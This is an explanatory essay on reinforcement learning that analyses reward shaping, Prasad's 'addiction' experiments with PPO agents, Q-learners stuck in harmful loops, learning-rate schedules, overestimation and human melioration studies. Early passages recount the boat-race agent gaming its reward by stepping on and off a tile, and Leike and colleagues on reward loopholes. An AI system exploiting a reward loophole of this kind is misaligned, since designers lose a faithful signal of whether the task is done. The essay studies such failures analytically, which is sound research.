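Even under the theorem, single moves around a cycle can earn shaping reward, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against saying that the cycle generates none. Only the discounted sum of these rewards is outside the agent's control. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will learn well. In a navigation task analysed in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), potentials based on distance give an agent halfway to the goal a bonus of 0.5 for stepping into lava, because death ends the episode at potential zero. The best step forwards earns 0.12. Over whole episodes the two routes receive the same discounted bonus, so the bonuses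 do not change the optimal policy, but they strongly encourage an agent that has not yet learned that lava is harmful to step into it.

Leike and colleagues point out that the boat race's reward is not potential-based. That is why the agent can collect another 3 each time it steps on and off one tile. But a potential-based bonus would not make the boat complete laps. A lap also ends where it began, so its bonuses would cancel too, and the agent would lose 1 per step whatever it did. Potential-based shaping preserves the behaviour that the task reward already favours, and the boat race has no task reward that favours laps. A penalty of 3 for leaving an arrow tile backwards would work better. Stepping on and off would then earn no net bonus, while a full lap would still earn 12 in bonuses.

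### The drug tile

Prasad deliberately produced addiction-like behaviour in agents that used PPO, with some extra inputs to their value estimates modelled on psychological theories of emotion. Prasad produced seven behaviours named after psychiatric disorders, each by changing one number, the "dose". For addiction, the dose is the bonus an agent receives on a "drug" tile, and the measure of addiction is the share of time the agent spends there. The tile is in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and the goal is in the opposite corner. Prasad trained ten agents at each dose, generally for 600,000 steps, and then observed each for 40 episodes.

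Whether staying on the tile is optimal depends on how the bonus adds up. In Prasad's formula for a 3D version of the task, the agent receives the bonus on every step it spends at the drug, and the calculation below assumes the same for the grid version. It also assumes a limit of 324 steps, as in the navigation task with the lava, and a start equally far from the tile and the goal. The goal's reward is assumed to be the default in Farama's documentation for MiniGrid, a grid-world toolkit. This is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used, or about 0.96 for an agent that needs a dozen steps.

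Prasad uses a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent reaches the tile and stays there for the remaining 312 steps, its discounted bonuses add up to about 96 times the bonus. Staying is therefore worth more than reaching the goal once the bonus exceeds 0.96/96, or about 0.01.

| Bonus per step | Value of staying on the tile (goal: 0.96) | Observed share of time on the tile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
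| 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.76 |

At the two higher bonuses, the agents looped, which was the optimal policy. At 0.02, staying on the tile would have been worth twice as much as reaching the goal, but the agents spent no measurable time on the tile. The observed threshold for looping is between 0.02 and 0.05, or two to five times the break-even bonus. If the assumptions hold, the agents at 0.02 remained "healthy" because they failed to learn that staying on the tile was worth more.

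The estimated break-even bonus depends mainly on how long the agent can stay on the tile. With only 100 steps there, it would be about 0.015, still below 0.02. It would fall between 0.02 and 0.05 only if an episode allowed roughly 20 to 65 steps on the tile, which is short for a grid of this size but possible.

The agents probably miss the loop because the goal gives its whole reward at once, while a single step on the tile gives a fiftieth as much. An agent that visits the tile briefly learns little about how much reward staying would bring, and once it heads reliably for the goal, it rarely visits the opposite corner. The results at 0.05 fit this explanation, since the agents differed widely (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.77) even though the loop was worth about five times as much as the goal for all of them.

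Prasad likens the threshold, and the escalation above it, to findings from computational and animal models of addiction. But the designer's choice of goal reward, episode length and discount factor determines the bonus above which staying earns more than leaving. Halving the goal reward would halve that bonus, so a threshold in this task is weak evidence of a resemblance to animals.

Prasad also studied compulsive checking and found a way to break the loop without removing the bonus. At first, agents received a constant bonus each time they returned to a checkpoint. They ignored the bonus if it was below a certain size, and above that size they did nothing but check and never completed the task. Prasad then halved the bonus with each return, so that an episode's bonuses could total no more than twice the first one (the dose). Endless checking was no longer worthwhile, and the checking rate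 rose gradually with the dose, from 0.03 at the lowest to 0.36 at the highest in one environment.

### The near reward and the far reward

To model "impulsivity", Prasad lowered the discount factor, γ. Agents in a corridor could take a reward of 0.5 about three steps away or a reward of 1 about nine steps away. The near reward is worth 0.5γ³ and the far one γ⁹. These values are equal when γ⁶ = 0.5, which gives the break-even discount factor of about 0.89 that Prasad reports.

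The table compares the options at the moment the near reward would arrive, when the far one is still six steps away.

| Discount factor | Value of the far reward (near: 0.5) | Better option | Observed choice of the near reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (baseline) | 0.94 | far | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | far | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | far, just | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | near | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | near | 94% |

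The jump between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.8 is expected, because the break-even value lies between them. Above that value, however, the agents should never have chosen the near reward, yet they chose it about half the time. Discounting can't explain those choices, since at γ = 0.99 the far reward was worth nearly twice as much as the near one.

Many of the agents seem to have been switching between the two rewards, rather than half of them settling on each. Ten agents that each always made the same choice would give a 95% confidence interval of at least plus or minus 0.3 around the 61% at γ = 0.95, but Prasad's interval is 0.16. PPO here includes a small bonus for acting randomly, and the near reward is easier to find during early exploration. Either could have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The baseline agent had not learned the best policy, so it is a poor reference for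 how much "impulsivity" a lower discount factor adds.

It is also debatable whether the near reward is harmful. It gives a lower return per episode, and the learner treats each episode separately. But if a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, taking the near reward every time earns about 0.17 per step, compared with 0.11 for the far reward. The corridor is therefore a fair test of discounting, but it may not be a good model of a choice that harms the agent later.

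### Removing the cause

If a loop exists only because the reward function or the discount factor favours it, changing that setting and training further should end it. Prasad continued training the most severely affected agents, either with the setting returned to normal or, as a control, with it still altered. Each group had five seeds.

After Prasad removed the drug bonus, the share of time agents spent on the tile fell to 0.00, compared with 0.68 in the control group. From then on, an agent on the tile earned nothing for each further step there, so its estimate of the tile's value dropped until the goal became the best option again.

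Restoring the discount factor to 0.99 in the corridor had no such effect. The agents never chose the far reward, while the control group, which kept the low discount factor, chose it in 11% of cases. With only five seeds, that difference is well within the noise. But agents trained at γ = 0.99 from the start had chosen the far reward about half the time. The loop had been optimal under the low discount factor, and after the change it was a learning failure. The near reward was still 0.5, which matched the agents' estimates, so nothing prompted them to go further and learn that the far reward was now worth more.

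Prasad found a similar persistence in agents that had learned to avoid a dangerous route. Rewarding them for taking that route failed because they never took it, so they never received the reward. Temporarily penalizing the safe alternative worked. In two such tasks, the agents chose the route they had avoided 93% and 90% of the time after this treatment, compared with 20% when Prasad only removed the original cause. Prasad did not report trying an equivalent treatment in the corridor.

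### Replication in 3D

Prasad repeated the drug experiment in MiniWorld, a 3D environment that the agent sees as first-person images. The agent used an ordinary PPO network without the emotion-based inputs. Reaching a green box gave a reward of 1, and reaching a purple box gave the drug bonus. Across five seeds, the share of time at the drug was 0.00 without a bonus and 0.63, 0.78 and 0.74 with bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

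So the loop does not depend on the grid or on Prasad's special inputs. But the experiment is little help in locating the threshold, because all three doses are far above the break-even bonus of roughly 0.01. Episodes last up to 250 steps, and with γ = 0.99 even the smallest bonus is worth about 9 to an agent that stays at the drug for the whole episode, compared with at most 1 for the goal.

### Is the result trivial?

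One objection is that these experiments only show agents doing what they were rewarded for. Prasad replies that the altered rewards leave much of the outcome undetermined. None of them specifies which behaviours will persist after their cause is gone, and a reward that seems suited to producing a behaviour may not produce it. For example, Prasad first tried to produce checking by penalizing uncertainty, but the agents checked less.

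The objection is mostly right for the drug tile. Agents went to the tile when it paid enough and left when it stopped paying, and anyone could have predicted both from the reward function. Prasad describes the disorders as computational analogies, not clinical equivalents, and has not compared the agents' behaviour with data from humans or animals. The objection is weaker for the corridor, where agents kept choosing the near reward after the discount factor was restored to a value that no longer favoured it.

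Leike and colleagues faced a related complaint, that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see. They answered that designers do make mistakes when specifying rewards, and that reward gaming is a clear sign of a loophole in the reward function. They added that an agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, because doing so earns it more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. More training or better exploration would therefore leave the boat circling its tile. In Prasad's corridor, by contrast, the agents would earn more if they tried the far reward, because the restored discount factor already favours it.

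## How delayed harm is learned too slowly: learning rate, exploration and early experience

Prasad's corridor agents kept taking the near reward after their discount factor was restored and that reward was no longer the better choice. A Q-learner can get stuck in a similar way in the Home example. With r = 5, c = 1, L = 4 and γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values are 10 for the healthy option and about 7.8 for the harmful one, so staying healthy is better by the agent's own objective. But an agent whose estimates all start at zero can spend thousands of steps in the harmful loop.

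### Why the reward counts before the penalty

Suppose first that the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. On the first visit to the harmful option, the agent receives 5. Its estimate for the first penalty state is still zero, so the option's Q-value becomes 5. The agent then goes through the penalty states and lowers its estimates for the first three to −1. The fourth leads back to Home, which now looks valuable, so the estimate for the fourth becomes 3.5. The first penalty affects the harmful option's Q-value only on the second visit, and each later visit adds one more penalty.

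| Visit | Penalties included in the estimate | Q-value of the harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5.00 |
| 2 | the first | 4.10 |
| 3 | the first two | 3.29 |
| 4 | the first three | 2.56 |
| 5 | all four, and the next round's reward | 4.86 |

After that, the estimate swings less and less and settles at about 4.65, the correct value of repeating the loop forever. The estimate for the untried healthy option stays at zero, so an agent that never explores stays in the loop.

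A lower learning rate lengthens the delay. With α = 0.05, the estimate after 20 visits is about 2.9, which includes 64% of the immediate reward but only about 10% of the discounted penalties.

### How long the agent takes to escape

Once the loop's value has settled at 4.65, one healthy step followed by a return to the loop is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.65, or about 5.19. The healthy option is therefore already the better choice, but its estimate has to climb from zero past 4.65 before the agent prefers it. Each healthy try closes a fraction α of the gap to 5.19. If V is the loop's value, the number of tries needed is the smallest n for which

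(1 − α)^n < 1 − V/(1 + γV)

With α = 0.05, this gives 45 tries of the healthy option. At ε = 0.1 with two actions, the agent takes that option on 5% of its decisions, so it needs about 900 decisions, give or take 130. Most of those decisions start a five-step harmful round, so the 900 decisions take about 4,300 steps. With α = 0.5, four tries and about 80 decisions are enough.

The other settings matter too. Each row of this table changes one setting from the baseline of α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and r = 5.

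| Setting | Healthy tries needed | Decisions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 900 |
| α = 0.5 | 4 | 80 |
| ε = 0.01 | 45 | 9,000 |
| r = 7 | 104 | 2,080 |
| γ = 0.75 | 93 | 1,860 |
| γ = 0.99 | 67 | 1,340 |

A larger harmful reward slows the escape even though the healthy option is still better. Escape is also slow when the discount factor is just above the break-even value of 0.74 or close to 1. Just above 0.74, a healthy try is worth barely more than the loop, so the agent switches only once its estimate is almost exact. Close to 1, both values are large, so the healthy estimate has further to rise from zero.

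These figures assume that the environment is deterministic, the loop's value settles before the first healthy try, and the healthy estimate starts at zero. If the agent learns both values at the same time, escape takes somewhat longer. After the switch, the healthy estimate builds on itself and rises towards 10, so the agent does not go back.

More exploration speeds up the escape but lowers the average reward afterwards. An agent that has learned to stay healthy but still explores with ε = 0.1 takes the harmful option on 5% of its decisions and averages a reward of 0.83 per step instead of 1. With ε = 0.5, it would average 0.5.

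### Why a high learning rate can backfire

In the example, α = 0.5 looks far better than α = 0.05 only because every outcome is certain. When rewards vary, a high learning rate makes the estimate follow the latest outcomes. With a fixed rate and independent outcomes, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single outcome.

Suppose the harmful option still pays 5 on average, but with a standard deviation of 4. Its estimate would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 2.3 at α = 0.5 and 0.64 at α = 0.05. The correct values of the two options differ by only 2.2. If the noise is normally distributed, and ignoring knock-on effects, the harmful option would look better about one time in six at α = 0.5 and almost never at α = 0.05.

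An agent also takes longer to correct an underestimate of the healthy option than an overestimate of the harmful one. If it overrates the harmful option, it chooses it and soon gets evidence against it. But if a few poor outcomes lead it to underrate the healthy option, it stops choosing that option and has to wait for random exploration to correct the estimate.

Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, prove a general version of this trade-off for tabular Q-learning with a fixed learning rate α. Their upper bound on the mean squared error combines the error in the starting estimates, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − αc at each step, with a lasting error that grows with α. The number c depends on exploration through (ε/number of actions)^m, where m reflects how many steps it takes to get around the world. If m = 4, halving ε divides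 c by 16, so weak exploration could be much more damaging when the better option is several moves away than it is at Home. Actual learning may be faster than the bound implies. The bound applies to agents that mix random actions with a smoothed preference for high Q-values, and Nanda and Chen know of no such analysis for plain epsilon-greedy exploration.

### First choices and starting values

Two identical agents at Home can behave differently for a long time because of their first few choices. For example, both might have α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, start with estimates of zero, and choose randomly between options with equal estimates.

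If an agent takes the harmful option first, its estimate for that option becomes 0.25, so it keeps choosing that option. On average, it makes about 20 decisions before it first tries the healthy option. By then, its estimate for the harmful option is about 2.9, and one try of the healthy option gives that option an estimate of only 0.18. If the agent instead takes the healthy option first and repeats it five times, its estimate for that option reaches about 0.30. If it then happens to try the harmful option, its estimate for that option becomes 0.25, which is too low to change its preference.

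*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), which discusses reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, describes this kind of bias as falling into the basin of attraction of an earlier choice, even when other options are worth more.

Higher starting values can remove the dependence on luck. If every estimate starts at 10, the harmful option's estimate drops below 10 after roughly 80 rounds at α = 0.05. The agent then tries the healthy option, finds that it is worth 10, and stays with it, without random exploration. Researchers call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. This works only if the starting value is at least as high as the best option's true value, which a designer may not know. A starting value of zero can be pessimistic or optimistic depending on the rewards. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports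 that, in a small test problem, agents starting from zero rarely selected actions with negative values, which slowed learning.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example of early experience stopping a Q-learner from finding a better option. The world is a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10, eight steps from the start, and two pits that also end the episode. Every step before the last gives a reward of −0.1. Jueng changed the pits' reward from −10 to +5 and trained ten agents with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.3 for 600 episodes. All ten learned to go to a pit, and every training episode ended in one. The discounted return from the start is about 4.0 for the nearest pit and 6.4 for the goal, so the agents failed to maximize their own objective. The nearest pit is four steps away, and falling into it ends the episode before the agent can find the goal.

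When Jueng raised the pits' reward to 20, all ten agents again went to a pit, but now this was the best policy, as it is once the pit reward exceeds about 7.8. The agents behaved the same way at +5 and +20, so distinguishing the two cases required calculating the optimal policy. Jueng admits first misreading the +5 result as agents exploiting a badly chosen reward.

The pit, like the near reward in Prasad's corridor, is an imperfect example of a harmful option, because over many episodes it yields slightly more reward per step than the goal (about 1.18 versus 1.16).

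### Addicted and healthy agents in a 22-state world

Ognibene and colleagues built an environment where the harm is delayed and hard to learn about. An agent starts in the middle of a row of neutral states. A healthy state at one end gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to the start. A state at the other end gives a reward of 10 but leads into 14 aftermath states. Most steps in the aftermath carry a penalty of 1.2, and actions there have random results. Only one action in one state offers a good chance of getting out, and it carries a penalty of 4. On average, the penalties in the aftermath add up to more than the reward of 10.

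The agents estimated values by combining tabular Q-learning (α = 0.05, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1) with a planner, which built a model of the world from experience but could make only a limited number of calculations per step. Ognibene and colleagues compared six mixtures, from pure Q-learning to pure planning, with 900 agents for each. Every agent spent 50 steps in a safe version of the world, without the large reward, and then 1,000 steps in the full version.

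At every mixture, the agents split into two groups, each visiting one of the two rewards almost exclusively. Healthy agents settled within 300 steps and addicted ones within 100. In longer runs with 100 pure Q-learners, the addicted agents needed around 100,000 steps to converge on the healthy behaviour, and most had switched by 200,000.

The late switch is good evidence that the loop was a learning failure. Neither the rewards nor the discount factor changed during the run, so the agents left the loop because their estimates improved. An agent that ran for only 10,000 steps would never have left it. The late switch also fits the convergence theorem, which puts no limit on how many steps learning can take.

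The escape takes far longer than the 4,300 steps calculated for Home, probably because of the layout. With nine actions and ε = 0.1, exploration selects any particular low-rated action on about 1.1% of steps. An agent heading for the large reward needs several moves in the other direction to reach the healthy state. The first visit to the large reward also raises an estimate by 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the first visit to the healthy reward.

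#### Planning, safe experience and change

Planning helped only when the agent had enough computing capacity. A standard planning method needs about 5,000 calculations to find the best policy in this world. With 50 calculations per step, about half the agents were addicted after 1,000 steps, and up to 90% after 10,000. Ognibene and colleagues attribute this increase to a poor model of the world combined with too little capacity to evaluate it. With 500 per step, up to 20% were addicted after 1,000 steps, and none of the pure planners were after 10,000. Mixtures of planning and Q-learning were generally more resistant than either alone.

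They lengthened the safe phase from 50 steps to 200 and 1,000 to test whether early random choices caused the split. Agents with more safe experience were less likely to become addicted at every mixture of Q-learning and planning, even though exploration still occasionally took them to the large reward. The harmful option itself was unchanged, so this result supports the early-experience explanation. Some pure Q-learners and pure planners still became addicted after 1,000 safe steps.

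In a Y-shaped version of the environment with an additional empty arm, Ognibene and colleagues moved the healthy reward to the end of that arm after 2,500 steps. The agents had to explore again, and a significant share of the previously healthy agents switched to the large reward. Pure planners switched quickly, while agents with a Q-learning component gradually unlearned their old route and then went to one reward or the other.

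The experiment supports Ognibene and colleagues' decision to distinguish such failures from steep discounting, which would make the loop optimal. It provides less evidence about the effects of the learning rate and exploration rate, because both stayed fixed.

### Learning-rate schedules

A learning rate that starts high and falls over time seems to offer both fast early learning and stable final estimates, but how fast it falls matters a great deal. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, compared a rate of 1/n at the nth update with the slower decline 1/n^ω, where ω is between one half and 1. They showed that the time to converge grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ) under the slower decline but can grow exponentially under 1/n, and they gave a simple example in which it does.

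The healthy option at Home is enough to show the difference. If an agent takes only that option, its estimate of the option's value should rise from 0 to 10. The table gives how many tries the estimate takes to reach 9.

| Learning rate | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1/n | about 5 billion |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 4,900 |
| fixed at 0.05 | 460 |
| fixed at 0.5 | 45 |

The 1/n schedule is so slow because the healthy option's estimate builds on itself. Most of the option's value comes from returning to Home, and the agent is still learning the value of Home. By the time that value has risen, the learning rate is tiny. The harmful option's reward is immediate, so the first visit sets its estimate to 5, a level that the healthy option takes about 530 tries to reach on its own. A schedule that meets the conditions of the convergence theorem can therefore favour the harmful option early in learning.

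*Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, by Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu, studies a learning rate that falls linearly to zero over the run. This schedule is an alternative to fixed and polynomially declining rates, and it has performed well in practice. However, the designer has to choose the length of the run in advance, and an agent still in a harmful loop near the end can barely change its estimates.

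*Dynamic Discounting in Decision-Making* (Martin and Jhala, 2022) varied both discounting and learning-rate schedules in a capture-the-flag experiment, but the results are weak evidence about Q-learning. Agents could earn small rewards for holding the flag or attacking, and a reward of 100 for bringing the flag home. The learning rate that fell fastest led to about twice as many captures as the other two schedules. Martin and Jhala suggest that agents with early success kept their good policy because later updates were small.

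However, the agents used PPO rather than Q-learning, and the paper does not state how many runs each result averages. Agents with what Martin and Jhala call exponential discounting captured the flag more often than agents with ordinary discounting, and Martin and Jhala interpret this as self-control. But the exponential formula, e^(−γt) with γ = 0.99, multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.37 per step, while ordinary discounting multiplies it by 0.99. The agents with exponential discounting therefore discounted future rewards much more steeply, and the experiment does not explain why they did better.

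### Overestimation from noisy rewards

Random rewards also tend to make Q-learning overestimate future rewards, and a low learning rate reduces this error but does not remove it. The update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 on average.

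Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, describe the resulting feedback loop, in which the inflated value raises the estimates for earlier states, which then inflate others. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a minimum size for the bias in a simple problem with learning rates of 1/n, and finds that noisier rewards and more actions increase the bias.

The effect can make a losing gamble look profitable. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt simulated roulette with 170 possible one-dollar bets and an option to leave, which pays $0. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best policy is to leave. After 100,000 updates of every action with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64, so an agent acting on either set of estimates would keep betting.

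This looks like a gambling addiction, and it can occur without steep discounting or an altered reward signal. But a bet is not a harmful option as defined here, because its average immediate reward is lower than that of leaving. The simulation also updated all actions in turn instead of letting an agent choose, so it shows why a loop could form but does not show an agent caught in one.

Overestimation differs from the useful optimism described above. Optimistic starting values fade as the agent gathers evidence, but the roulette values started at zero and rose far above any realistic figure after extensive experience.

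Van Hasselt's remedy, *Double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of estimates and trains them on different experiences. When the agent updates the first table, it uses that table to pick the best next action but takes the action's value from the second. An action overestimated by chance in one table is unlikely to be equally overestimated in the other. In the roulette simulation, the estimates approached the correct values much faster.

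The method can underestimate values. In a small grid world with random rewards of −12 or +10 per step, its value estimates were not much more accurate than Q-learning's after 10,000 steps, but its policies earned considerably more. Double DQN, the common version for neural networks, replaces the second table with a delayed copy of the same network, so the two sets of errors remain related. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two sets of estimates in a network with shared layers, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

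At Home, overestimation can't make the penalty look smaller, because the agent has no choice of action in the penalty states. In the world built by Ognibene and colleagues, each aftermath state offers several actions with random results, so overestimation could have made the aftermath look less harmful than it was. They did not measure whether it did.

### Multi-step updates and replay

One-step updates move a penalty back by only one state per visit, so an obvious improvement is to use several steps at once. A five-step update at Home adds up the whole harmful round before using an estimate, so all four penalties count from the first visit. The first target for the harmful option is then 5 − 3.1, or about 1.9, instead of 5. But 1.9 is still more than the untried healthy option's zero, so the agent needs exploration or a higher starting value to leave the loop.

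Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested updates that span more steps on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one correct action moves the agent forward, and a wrong action sends it back to the beginning. They trained DQN on stored data that covered the whole lock, so poor exploration could not explain any difference. As the lock grew longer, one-step DQN got worse faster than a 64-step version, because errors in the estimates accumulated along the lock.

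The drawback of longer updates is that they include the results of whatever the agent happened to do next. Suppose an agent at Home has learned the correct values, takes a healthy step and then explores the harmful option. A five-step update gives the healthy step a target of about 8.0 instead of 10, because it includes the loss from the later mistake. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias grows with each poor action the update includes. The paper's method extends an update through a recorded action only if that action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives. On a combination-lock task, the method's estimates were more accurate than those of one-step and fixed multi-step updates.

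*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that agents using a related approach succeeded 75.7% of the time on five long maze tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, while one-step learning solved none of them.

*Experience replay* also speeds learning, by storing past steps and reusing them for further updates, as DQN does. In the settled loop at Home with α = 0.05, replaying a single healthy step 45 times would change the agent's preference as much as 45 new tries. But healthy steps make up only about 1% of what the looping agent stores at ε = 0.1, so random sampling would rarely select them. When rewards vary, replaying one unusually good or bad outcome many times gives the agent no new information about the average.

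## Harm the agent cannot see in its state

The addicted Q-learners in the 22-state world eventually recovered because each penalty arrived in a state they could recognise, so enough visits corrected their estimates. This correction does not happen if the harm changes something the agent's state leaves out. Later losses then count equally against every action, and the agent can prefer the harmful option permanently.

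### Ten recent choices

On each trial, an agent chooses "long" or "short". Long pays n and short pays n + 3, where n is the number of long choices among the agent's last ten. An agent that always chooses long earns 10 per trial, and one that always chooses short earns 3. Short is a harmful option because, compared with choosing long, it pays 3 more immediately but lowers both payoffs by 1 on each of the next ten trials.

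Suppose the state does not record past choices. Every trial then looks the same, and the Q-table has one state and two entries, which settle at

Q(long) = n̄ + γ max Q

Q(short) = n̄ + 3 + γ max Q

Here n̄ is the average value of n when the agent chooses. Once the estimates have settled, an epsilon-greedy agent's choices do not depend on n, so n̄ is the same in both lines. The future term is also the same, because both actions lead back to the only state. The agent's estimate for short is therefore 3 higher than its estimate for the other action at every discount factor.

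Starting out with long doesn't protect the agent. An agent that has always chosen long earns 10, then receives 13 when it tries short once. As it chooses short more often, both payoffs fall. It may alternate between the options for a while as its old, high estimates come down, but its estimate for short ends up 3 higher than its estimate for long.

Now suppose the agent can see its last ten choices in order. Choosing long costs 3 immediately and adds 1 to the payoff on each of the next ten trials, whatever the agent does then. Long is the better choice when

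γ + γ² + … + γ^10 > 3

which is true above γ ≈ 0.76. The table shows how far the correct estimate for long is above or below the estimate for short.

| Discount factor | Past choices hidden | Past choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −2.0 |
| 0.9 | −3 | +2.9 |
| 0.99 | −3 | +6.5 |

Raising the discount factor therefore helps only when the state is visible. When it is hidden, switching to average reward does not help either, because Differential Q-learning subtracts the same running average from both payoffs, which leaves the gap between them at 3.

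At γ = 0.9, always choosing short gives a discounted return of 30 and always choosing long gives 100, so the loop is a learning failure by the agent's own objective. The agent could follow the better policy without any memory, but its Q-values compare single choices, and the advantage of long appears only over several choices in a row.

Comparing whole policies would reveal the advantage if the agent tried each policy for enough trials. Suppose it alternates between blocks of long and blocks of short. With ten trials per block, long earns 45 in total and short earns 85, because each block starts with the payoffs left by the previous one. Long earns more only when blocks last at least 16 trials. With 100 trials per block, long earns 945 and short earns 355.

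In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan analysed the general problem of *partial observability*, in which the agent may receive the same observation in different underlying states. They showed that Q-learning on observations still converges if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, but to the solution of a different problem, in which each observation's rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states behind it. The exploration policy determines the weights in those averages. In the ten-choice task, the policy affects n̄ but not the gap of 3.

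They also showed that the best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random, whereas a greedy Q-learner always picks the same action for the same observation. That limitation doesn't matter here, because the best policy overall is to always choose long.

### Melioration

Such tasks come from psychology. Richard Herrnstein, with Drazen Prelec and other colleagues, argued that people and animals tend to choose whichever option currently gives the higher rate of reward, ignoring how the choice changes later rewards. They called this *melioration*. The theory began as an explanation of the *matching law*, an experimental finding that an option's share of choices tends to equal its share of rewards (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013, *Melioration as Rational Choice*). Herrnstein and Prelec later applied it to addiction. In the ten-choice task, melioration predicts that people will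 choose short every time, as the single-state Q-learner does.

*High Level of Construal and Psychological Distance Reduce Melioration* used almost the same payoffs with people. One button earned N coins and the other N + 3, where N was the number of times the participant had pressed the first button in the last five trials. The shorter window makes the better option less attractive. It cuts that option's long-run earnings from 10 to 5 per trial and raises the break-even discount factor to about 0.83.

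The immediate rewards can also cross, so that the better long-run option gives more than the alternative at first and less later. *When Things Get Worse before they Get Better* (Otto, Markman and colleagues, 2009) used a task of this kind, with rewards that depended on the last 20 choices. The best policy was to choose option A every time, but once A made up more than about 30% of recent choices, B gave a larger reward on the next trial. Simple models that learn from prediction errors get stuck near the point where the rewards cross. Many people do too, although earlier experiments found that a substantial number got past it.

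The 40 participants also responded to how the experimenters described the incentive. When choices earned points, people who could win a ticket for a prize draw chose A 59% of the time, compared with 39% for people who had to avoid losing one. When choices cost points, the effect reversed, to 33% for people who could win a ticket and 52% for people who had to avoid losing one. The state was equally hidden from everyone, so hidden state can't fully explain human melioration. Herrnstein et al. (1993) had also proposed that melioration has motivational and cognitive sources.

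### Making the state visible

If a missing state causes the problem, showing people the state should help. Gureckis and Love tested this in *Short Term Gains, Long Term Pains* (2009) with a game about extracting oxygen on Mars. Participants repeatedly chose between two robots. The short-term robot always produced more oxygen on the current trial, but choosing it reduced what both robots produced later. For some participants, a row of ten lights showed the system's current state.

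People with informative lights chose better than people without them. Lights that made it easy to generalise from one state to the next helped more than lights that made it hard. Gureckis and Love explained the results with a reinforcement learning model in which a distinct cue for each state lets the learner keep separate value estimates, much as Q-learning does when its table has separate entries. In another experiment, they found that noise in the state cues did more damage than equal noise in the rewards. This fits the model, since noise in the rewards averages out over many trials, while misreading the state makes the learner update the wrong estimate.

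Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, varied how much the lights revealed. The robots' payoffs differed by 10 points, and both rose by up to 70 points with the number of long-term choices among the last nine. So even a fairly impatient agent would prefer the long-term robot if it could see the state, as long as its discount factor was above about 0.56. Zaval and Gureckis analysed data from 180 participants, who each made 500 choices with zero, two, five or ten lights. With ten lights, each possible count of long-term choices had its own light, whereas with five, each light stood for two counts.

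The ten-light group chose the long-term robot significantly more often than the two-light and five-light groups, but its advantage over the group without lights was less certain (p = 0.06). Only the five-light group did not choose the long-term robot significantly more than half the time. Its display returned to the first light after the fifth, so participants who were making progress saw the light that had earlier accompanied the lowest payoffs. Misleading information about the state may therefore be no better than none. In a follow-up with 40 people, some participants who saw the repeating display seemed to hold back at the point where the lights started again. Removing the repetition changed how people moved between states but barely affected the share of long-term choices (54% compared with 52%).

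The main experiment's results call for caution because Zaval and Gureckis excluded 12 people who pressed the same button on more than 95% of trials. This exclusion removes people who were not paying attention, but it would also remove anyone who found the best strategy early and stuck to it.

Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that telling participants what the other option would have paid on each trial severely hindered their long-term choices. In the ten-choice task, the same information would show that short pays 3 more on every trial, but not how choosing it affects n.

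### How much evidence a good learner needs

Sims and colleagues challenged the view that melioration is irrational. Twelve students each made 800 choices between two buttons that sometimes paid 2 cents. One button was better in the long run. If a student had chosen it n times in the last ten choices, it paid with probability n/15 and the other button paid with probability n/15 + 1/3. Always choosing the better button would earn about $10.67, and never choosing it would earn about $5.33. The students averaged $7.72. Seven significantly favoured the worse button and three the better one.

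The students did not know that their last ten choices mattered, so Sims and colleagues built a Bayesian learner, which starts with many possible explanations and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. It inferred how many past choices mattered, which sequences of choices were equivalent and how often each button paid in each situation. Given individual students' choices and rewards, it often estimated that the worse button was better in the long run. It also favoured the worse button when it made its own choices, although its objective was to maximize total reward.

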